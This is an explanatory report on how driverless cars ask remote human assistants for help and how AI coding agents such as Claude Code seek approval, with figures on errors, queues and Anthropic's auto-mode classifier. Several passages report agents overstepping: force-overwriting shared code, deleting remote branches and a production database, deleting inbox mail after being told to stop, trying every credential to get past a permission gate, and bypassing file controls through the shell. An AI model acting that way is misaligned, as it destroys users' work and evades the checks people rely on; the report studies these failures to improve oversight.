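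### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented wrong answer comes from Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (March 2026). It happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear weather and daylight.

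A school bus had stopped to pick up students in the right westbound lane of a street with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

A Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

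In this case, the car detected its uncertainty, asked, and stayed where it was until the reply came, so both the asking rule and the fallback worked. The failure was in the answer and in how the car used it.

NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant answered "No". The wording may have contributed, because the question combines two facts. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, or that it was one with its signals off. The assistant may also have seen other cars driving past and taken that as a sign that the bus wasn't loading. Separate questions about the bus and about its lights and stop arms would at least have shown which fact the assistant got wrong. Overseas staffing can't explain the error, because the assistant was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter, because the bus was stationary.

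The car had asked for a fact and still had to decide whether to go, but in practice the "No" served as permission. A single answer may be too weak to serve as permission. Suppose a car estimates a 90% chance that a bus's signals are on, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the signals are on in 900, and the assistants wrongly answer "No" in 45 of them. The signals are off in the other 100, and the assistants correctly answer "No" in 95. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is still 45 in 140, or about 32%.

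If the car asked a second assistant and got another "No", the chance would fall to about 2.4%, assuming the two assistants make mistakes independently. They might not, since both would read the same ambiguous question and see the same video.

Checking the answer against the car's own sensors would avoid that problem. The car could stay stopped after a "Yes", and also after a "No" if its cameras still detected flashing red lights or an extended arm. In the second case, it would wait until the bus retracted its arms or drove off. This would probably have prevented the violation if the car's cameras had detected the signals, but NTSB's account doesn't establish that they did. The car would sometimes wait unnecessarily, and it would need a way to get a second opinion if it mistook a parked bus for a loading one.

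The case also shows a limit to Waymo's assurance that its cars can reject bad advice. A car can reject a proposed path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it would find a wrong answer about a fact much harder to reject, since it asked because it was unsure of that fact.

The remote assistant's answer may not fully explain the Austin incident. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration a month before the incident, describes a fault in which Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had already updated the software of 3,067 vehicles when it filed the report.

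The violations continued after the update. By late January 2026, the cars had at least two dozen violations in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished the update, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. NHTSA is still looking for the causes of the later violations, so it isn't clear how many followed a wrong answer from a remote assistant. NTSB expected its own investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January.

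### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a few weeks before the wrong answer in Austin, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. During the outage, remote assistants answered many of the cars' questions too late.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of a power outage. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the outage, but a spike in these requests created a backlog that delayed some replies and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park.

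The delays also affected emergency services and buses. Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. At a hearing in March, a city supervisor showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline. This delayed people who could have helped clear the cars.

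A small increase in the number of questions could overwhelm a team of this size. In an invented example, 70 assistants who take 30 seconds per request can answer 140 requests a minute, but 3,000 cars that each ask every 20 minutes send 150. The backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after an hour 600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than four minutes if the assistants answer in order.

With a large team, there is little warning before this happens. The table uses a standard queueing model in which requests arrive at random and answer times vary around an average of 30 seconds.

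| Each of 3,000 cars asks every | Requests per minute | Average wait before an assistant is free |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 50 | Almost none |
| 25 minutes | 120 | About half a second |
| 22 minutes | 136 | About 12 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 150 | Grows for as long as the surge lasts |

A company that watched only the average wait could therefore believe it had plenty of spare capacity when it was close to the limit. Part of the fleet could also be enough to cause the surge. If 1,000 cars in one city each asked every six minutes during a blackout, they would send about 167 requests a minute.

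Driverless cars normally send questions at different times because they run into different problems. In a power cut, they all run into dark traffic lights, so their questions arrive together. Waiting is also less likely to settle these questions, because a traffic light can stay dark all evening, while a delivery van blocking a lane may drive off within a minute.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggests that the way companies assess, sort and assign requests may make such delays worse. He notes that some of the cars in San Francisco were blocking others. An assistant who answered the oldest request first might release a car that had nowhere to go while the car blocking it still waited for help. Smith was partly speculating, and he wrote before Waymo had published its account, but the order of answers matters for any group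 of cars that can block one another.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls seemed to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. The distinction is less clear for a system that relies on questions, because stalls can depend on both how often the software sends questions and how many people the company assigns to answer them.

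Waymo responded by changing when its cars ask for confirmation. The company said it had introduced the checks out of caution in its early deployment and was now adjusting them to its larger fleet. It began giving cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. One piece of information about the whole area thus replaces many separate questions about individual junctions. This should reduce the backlog, but the cars will also cross some junctions where an assistant would have told them to wait. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how often assistants had been catching real dangers, which Waymo's account does not report.

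Even with the old rule, pulling over before asking would have been a better fallback, because the car would have delayed its passenger without blocking the junction. That isn't always possible, since a car may not detect that it needs help until it is already in the traffic lane.

### Seven companies' answers to a senator

In February 2026, Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies. Their replies describe quite different powers.

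| Company | What its assistants can do | Limit or fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if nobody answers |
| May Mobility | Approve choices the vehicle proposes, or suggest others | The vehicle can reject, adjust or delay the suggestion |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan, or suggest another path | The vehicle stays in a safe state, and field staff may come to it |
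| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | The vehicle moves to a safe state if it loses its connection |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car forward or back, and drive it directly as a last resort | Direct control starts at 2 mph or less and can't exceed 10 mph |
| Waymo | Answer questions, ask for a lane or propose a path | A special team can also prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, a tool Waymo says it has used only in training |
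| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | The vehicle can pull over without help |

May Mobility and Motional come closest to using permission requests and plan approval. When a May Mobility vehicle proposes an action outside its pre-approved behaviour, an assistant can approve it. Motional's car stops, sends a description of the situation and its proposed plan, and waits for approval or an alternative, such as two lane changes to get around a crowded pickup area. Tesla's operators have the widest powers because they can drive the car themselves at low speed.

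In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles ask for help. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that it was "not material" to its cars' performance, because the cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone replies. But it said that requests per mile had fallen. May Mobility argued that companies' figures weren't comparable and could mislead.

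Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. This suggests that the cars have learned to go around obstacles, but Motional gave only the share for this type of request, so the total number of requests could have risen or fallen.

Markey's office also compared average transmission delays, which ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. It cites research that found a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. For a stopped car that asks a question, a few hundred milliseconds matter much less than how long it waits in the queue and how accurate the answer is. The delay matters more if the scene is changing quickly or an operator controls the car directly.

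All seven companies said their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office thought the Austin case put this in doubt. One case can't show how often the safeguard fails, but Waymo could have provided more evidence. Markey had asked each company to describe any crash, disengagement or near-miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Waymo replied on 17 February, five weeks after its car passed the bus in Austin, and withheld its answer to that question as confidential. The NTSB published the assistant's "No" two weeks later.

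### Whether advice amounts to driving

Koopman argues that the companies' distinction between advising and driving is misleading. His *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* responds to Waymo's testimony at a Senate hearing that month. He thinks an assistant who tells a car what colour a traffic light is is doing part of the driving. Waymo had told the senators that the assistant's reply was only "one additional input". Koopman answers that an accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one input to a computer.

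The classification matters because a driver needs a licence and can be held accountable for mistakes. On the scale set by SAE International, an engineering body, a Level 4 vehicle handles all the driving within set conditions without relying on a person. At Level 2, a person must supervise the automation throughout. Koopman suggests that Waymo's cars may drop to Level 2 for some tens of seconds whenever they ask for help. Smith looks instead at what the car does while it waits. He would still call it Level 4 if it drives on safely or reaches a safe stop, but thinks Level 3 might fit if it halts in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

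The companies reply that the vehicle remains in charge. Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so, and Motional's assistants can't steer, brake or accelerate. Waymo adds that TÜV SÜD, an outside auditor, examined its programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed an industry consortium's guidelines on remote assistance. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo's assistants don't steer the cars, but it doesn't settle Koopman's objection, because the industry wrote the definition that the auditor applied. Aurora says it led that work.

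Koopman's argument is most persuasive when an answer decides what the car does next. In Austin, the car waited for the assistant's reply and acted on it, although she touched no pedal. His argument is weaker for the many requests that a car withdraws or resolves by itself, and checking whether a car is clean is not driving by any definition. He also thinks the label matters less than whether the car and its assistant are safe enough together.

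### The missing counts

Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. That figure reflects the combined performance of the cars and their assistants, which is what Koopman wants to assess. It can't show whether asking assistants questions made the cars safer, because a fleet could have a good crash record despite many wrong answers, or because its assistants corrected many mistakes.

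The single published error from Austin is compatible with error rates as different as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. On the assumptions in the queueing example, 70 assistants could answer about 200,000 requests a day, or about 20,000 if they were busy only a tenth of the time. At 20,000 requests a day, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 20 wrong answers a day, most of which might do no harm and never become public. A rate of 1 in a million would mean about one wrong answer every seven weeks.

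Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's school bus violations are known mainly because the buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on chance witnesses. Wrong answers about cones or dark traffic lights leave no similar record. Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, but dividing the reported violations by that number would give too low a rate if most buses have no camera. The rate would also combine violations by cars that got a wrong answer with violations by cars that never asked.

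To judge the arrangement, someone would need not only a complete count of requests but also how many the cars withdrew, how long the other requests waited for an answer, and how often the assistants were wrong. A wrong "No" about a bus's signals is far worse than a wrong "Yes", so the two errors need separate counts. Advice that cars rejected also needs its own count, since some of it may have been correct. Cases in which a car was wrong and didn't ask are the hardest to find because they appear in no record of requests.

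The companies already have much of this information. Waymo logs every interaction, audits a sample, and measures each assistant's accuracy and speed. It also trains assistants on recordings of real events. It could mix recordings with known answers into the assistants' ordinary work and measure how often they are wrong when they don't expect a test. Publishing the results would give designers an error rate for trained professionals, which the laboratory experiments on permission requests can't provide.

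## Records of software agents that must seek approval

Driverless-car companies won't disclose how often their vehicles ask for help, but Anthropic publishes figures on how users respond to requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on their computers. The figures show how often users approve a request, but rarely whether approving it was the right decision.

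### Forms of approval

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). Such requests usually come with a short list of answers, some of which approve much more than the action shown. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user asks OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex shows a dense shell script and offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". Because "sed -i" rewrites files in place, a user who picks this answer also approves later edits to files she hasn't mentioned.

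A user's answer to a permission request can create a standing rule. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions. Some offer a fixed menu, such as "always", "once" or "never". Others accept structured rules or ordinary sentences, and one lets users write whole programs. Five use the task and its context to predict what the user would permit, without asking for any rules. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two others update their rules from users' answers but don't let users reverse an update, so one hasty "yes" could decide many later cases.

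To enforce a rule such as "never delete anything", software must also identify which tools delete things. Yan built a classifier that reads each tool's description and tested it on 120 tools, many of them deliberately difficult. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

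Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a planning mode in which Claude Code reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, normally without editing source files. The user can then edit the plan, tell Claude Code to keep planning and explain what to change, or approve the plan. If she approves it, she can either review each edit herself or let Claude Code work under automated review, which ends routine permission requests for the steps that follow.

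Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode requested approval for every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking for approval. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but it once created an email draft under that setting without asking. When questioned, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, did not let users withdraw a session's access to a folder. Codex had a clear switch for automated review, but it applied to every tool in the session. Michael and Roesner conclude that these products mostly make people choose between frequent requests and an automated reviewer they can barely see or control.

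### What users approve and reject

Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission requests but reject 39% of plans, Anthropic reported in August 2026. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking. Anthropic says 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed a program such as Python to run any script, which is nearly the same. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all active users or only those with rules, so the share of active users with such a broad rule could be from about 24% to 48%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

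Anthropic takes the gap between 3% and 39% as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than single actions. If they do, that would suggest that high-level choices make better questions. But the gap could also arise because a plan contains many steps, and one bad step is enough to reject it. If each step had an independent 3% chance of containing something the user would refuse, a user who judged plans exactly as she judged single actions would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps.

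Users may also reject a good plan because they want to improve it. The prompt's only negative answer is "No, keep planning", so a user who wants one more test added may give the same answer as one who has spotted a dangerous deletion. People who switch on planning mode have also chosen to review a plan, perhaps because the job is difficult, whereas permission requests interrupt everyone. A fair test would put the same known flaw into some plans and some single requests, then count how many people caught it in each case.

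*Let the Agent Do It?* asked practitioners how they handle agents' requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so the few refusals in Anthropic's data may mostly concern riskier actions. Large majorities were comfortable with read-only access, but 62% said they would never give an agent sensitive data and 56% said they would never give it full administrator rights. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and people can approve things they had said they would never allow, as some of Yan's participants did.

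### Handing routine approvals to a classifier

Anthropic released a preview of *auto mode* in March 2026. In this mode, a language model classifier reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic later compared this classifier with professional testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the classifier reviews. The table combines that account with the current rules on when a person decides.

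| Action | Who decides in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | Nobody; it runs |
| Editing a file inside the project folder | Nobody; it runs, and the user can inspect or reverse it with version control |
| An action the user has banned | The user's rule; it never runs |
| An action the user has marked "always ask" | The user |
| Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | The classifier, unless a narrow rule already allows them |
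| Whatever comes next after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session | The user |

Auto mode also suspends users' broadest rules, such as those allowing any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block the action when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the classifier considers the same evidence again and reasons at length before making a final decision. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, so most blocks don't interrupt the user.

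Anthropic tested the first version of the classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work and on 52 real cases of overreach. The first stage blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreach. Both stages together blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreach, though with only 52 cases the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since made a newer model the default classifier, and these figures may not apply to it.

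A later comparison used sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

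The comparison favours auto mode, but it leaves out how often each kind of session was flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then be found in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would look worse. Users also chose their own mode, and people who pick manual approval may do riskier work. The figure for manual approval also doesn't show that a person read and approved each harmful action, because a broad rule could have allowed the action without a request.

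Auto mode became the default on 14 August for individual and team plans, and interactive terminal sessions on every plan now start in it. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), based on a check of the product on 12 November, confirms this and lists the exceptions. Scripted sessions, and sessions in organisations that use the settings for American health-privacy law, still start in manual mode. Nobody is available to approve actions in a scripted session, so the software refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program allows it. Claude Code also refuses an action if the classifier returns no verdict. In both cases the lack of an answer counts as a refusal, as it does for Zhang and colleagues' household robot.

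### What an approval covers

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged consent. It usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a set of code changes proposed for merging into a project. Cleaning it up could mean correcting its description, or rewriting its history and forcing the new version over the shared copy, which can erase other people's work. The agent forced the overwrite, and the classifier treated the user's remark as permission.

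Under the classifier's existing instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order. Anthropic tried further changes to the instructions but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

Anthropic's records include other cases with similar gaps. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", or old lines of work on a project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name. A third wanted read-only access to billing records, and the agent sought a role with full control of the account. A short question could have settled each of the first two cases. In the first, the agent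 could have asked, "Only the branches on this computer, or the shared ones too?" This would have worked better than "May I run this command?" because it states the choice that the request left open.

A reviewer that understands scope should also judge the same action differently when the user's instructions differ. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests this by placing each scenario in four authorisation contexts. In one part of the test, three models judged both cases correctly in 4, 23 and 20 of the 24 linked pairs. A designer therefore can't assume that a model that recognises dangerous commands can also tell whether the user has allowed them.

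Earlier approvals are weak evidence of what a user wants later. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that learns from a developer's decisions when to ask. In a test with a simulated developer who approved 95% of requests, the system inferred a preference for fewer interruptions and stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans, though it still asked when there were signs of serious risk. Real users of Claude Code approve an even larger share of requests. If the system interpreted their approvals the same way, it would relax its checks for people who might only be tired or in a hurry. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against this inference, and a third of its survey respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time.

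Permissions can also outlast the job they were meant for. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes one report of a user who switched off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a slower version of the problem, in which each "always allow" gives an agent more access and no mechanism reduces it again. An expiry date on each permission would help, but users would again have to answer some of the approval requests.

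An agent can overreach without breaking any permission. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed others as well. Refusals can also be ambiguous. A user who doesn't let an agent read a password file might mean that this file is private, or that the agent shouldn't use the password at all. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users say which they mean.

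### Requests that agents word themselves

Whoever describes an action can influence the decision about it, so Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and command results from the classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not a claim such as "this is safe because the user approved it earlier". When the engineers included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on the overreach cases. When it saw only the commands, it missed the least overreach but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

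With the results hidden, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found a name in a list or made it up. This matters if, for example, the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job. Anthropic later gave the classifier some facts from outside the agent's account. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives information about which files have changes.

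People can't easily review requests this way, because many need the explanation to understand the command. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. In the survey, 63% of respondents doubted whether agents did what they claimed. Plans make this problem worse, because the agent writes all the text the user approves. A plan is easier to read than an exact command, but it may leave out the step that matters. Software that compares each command with the approved plan could catch some omissions if it treats unlisted steps as unapproved.

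### Instructions to ask and rules that enforce asking

Yan recounts an incident in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, and it continued after she told it to stop. The software did not block deletions until she approved them, so she was relying on the agent to follow her instruction.

Yan doesn't explain why the agent failed to ask, but agents often fail to follow instructions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found such failures in 56 of its 290 public reports of damaged, lost or leaked files. In 38 of the 56, the agent ignored the instruction. In 28, with some overlap, the instruction was lost when the software shortened a long conversation to save space. A more obedient model would help with the first problem but not the second.

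If a user of Claude Code marks a tool "always ask", the software enforces that rule before the classifier sees the action, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. The tool won't run without an answer, even if the agent forgets or misreads the rule. But the rule has to cover every route to the same result. In 77 of the 290 reports, the software controlled the agent's built-in file tools but not equivalent shell commands, so an agent that couldn't delete a file with the built-in tools could still delete it through the shell.

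*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared written rules with an enforced gate, using four coding agents. With neutral instructions and no gate, the agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. With the gate, the software refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one run, it refused an agent seven times as the agent tried to clear a calendar lock with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The agent openly reported this at the end, but it had treated each refusal as a technical obstacle. The counts were too small to reach a verdict on any comparison under the test's own rules.

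In the same test, Claude Code turned to a person in 11 of 180 steps, or about 6%, a rare figure on how often an agent does so. The tasks were prepared for the test, so the figure can't show how often agents ask in ordinary work, and it doesn't show how many of the other 169 steps needed a question. Product settings also affect the rate. Auto mode encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions unless the user's request or a prepared set of instructions explicitly relies on them. Few questions in this mode therefore don't necessarily mean that the agent had few doubts.

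### Reviewing changes that can be undone

Human review contributed to 105 of the 290 file-damage reports. In 80 of these, the user had set actions to run without asking for approval, often to avoid the constant prompts. The reports can't show which setting is safest, because people post about disasters far more often than uneventful days, and nobody knows how many sessions ran under each setting. They do show the importance of being able to recover files, since 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved some permanent loss.

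The same researchers built a file system, YoloFS, that makes many advance approvals unnecessary. It holds every change in a temporary area and takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what the command did and reverse it. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and decides whether to keep them. YoloFS interrupts the user earlier only when a program tries to reach a file that no rule covers, such as a private key, because reading a secret can't be undone.

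In 11 tasks with hidden harmful effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the harmful changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but they stayed in a temporary area where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, with fewer interruptions. The approach covers only files, so it can't undo an email or a payment. It also depends on the user reviewing the final changes carefully, and a user who approves single commands without reading them might skim the final review as well.

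### Which decisions to leave to a person

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval during the work, while none relied on a language model to check actions against the user's intent. They took this as evidence that people are indispensable. That evidence is now weaker, because auto mode, which performs a very similar check, was already in preview at the time and has since become the default in a leading product.

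Their better argument is that some of the necessary information exists only in the user's head. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves open which risks she would accept, and no model can recover a preference she hasn't expressed. The classifier's misses support this, because it usually detected the danger but misjudged what the user had meant.

The case for automation rests on how people behave when they have to answer requests all day. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, people caught far fewer planted commands than the classifier did, and fewer still as sessions went on. Even the volunteers who saw Hossain and colleagues' clearest display refused only 76% of unsafe requests, along with 14% of harmless ones. The classifier's corresponding rates, 83% and 0.4%, were measured on different actions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason to expect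 ordinary users to do better across hundreds of commands.

Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Nobody has measured how much a careful reviewer catches, so it is unclear how much protection such a review adds.

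The user could also review only the actions that the classifier's first stage blocks, but it blocks too many harmless ones. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are overreach, she would get about 850 questions about harmless actions, while the full two-stage review wrongly blocks about 40. Even if she never made a mistake, she would stop only about one more case of overreach than the two-stage review. The extra questions might make sense for a live database, where one error could destroy a company's records, but hardly for a folder with a recent backup.

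Users can already make this distinction in their rules by marking a few tools or systems "always ask" and leaving the rest to the classifier, but it is hard to know which ones to mark. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database during a development task. Wang and colleagues trace the loss to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems. Asking about each command would not have changed that configuration.
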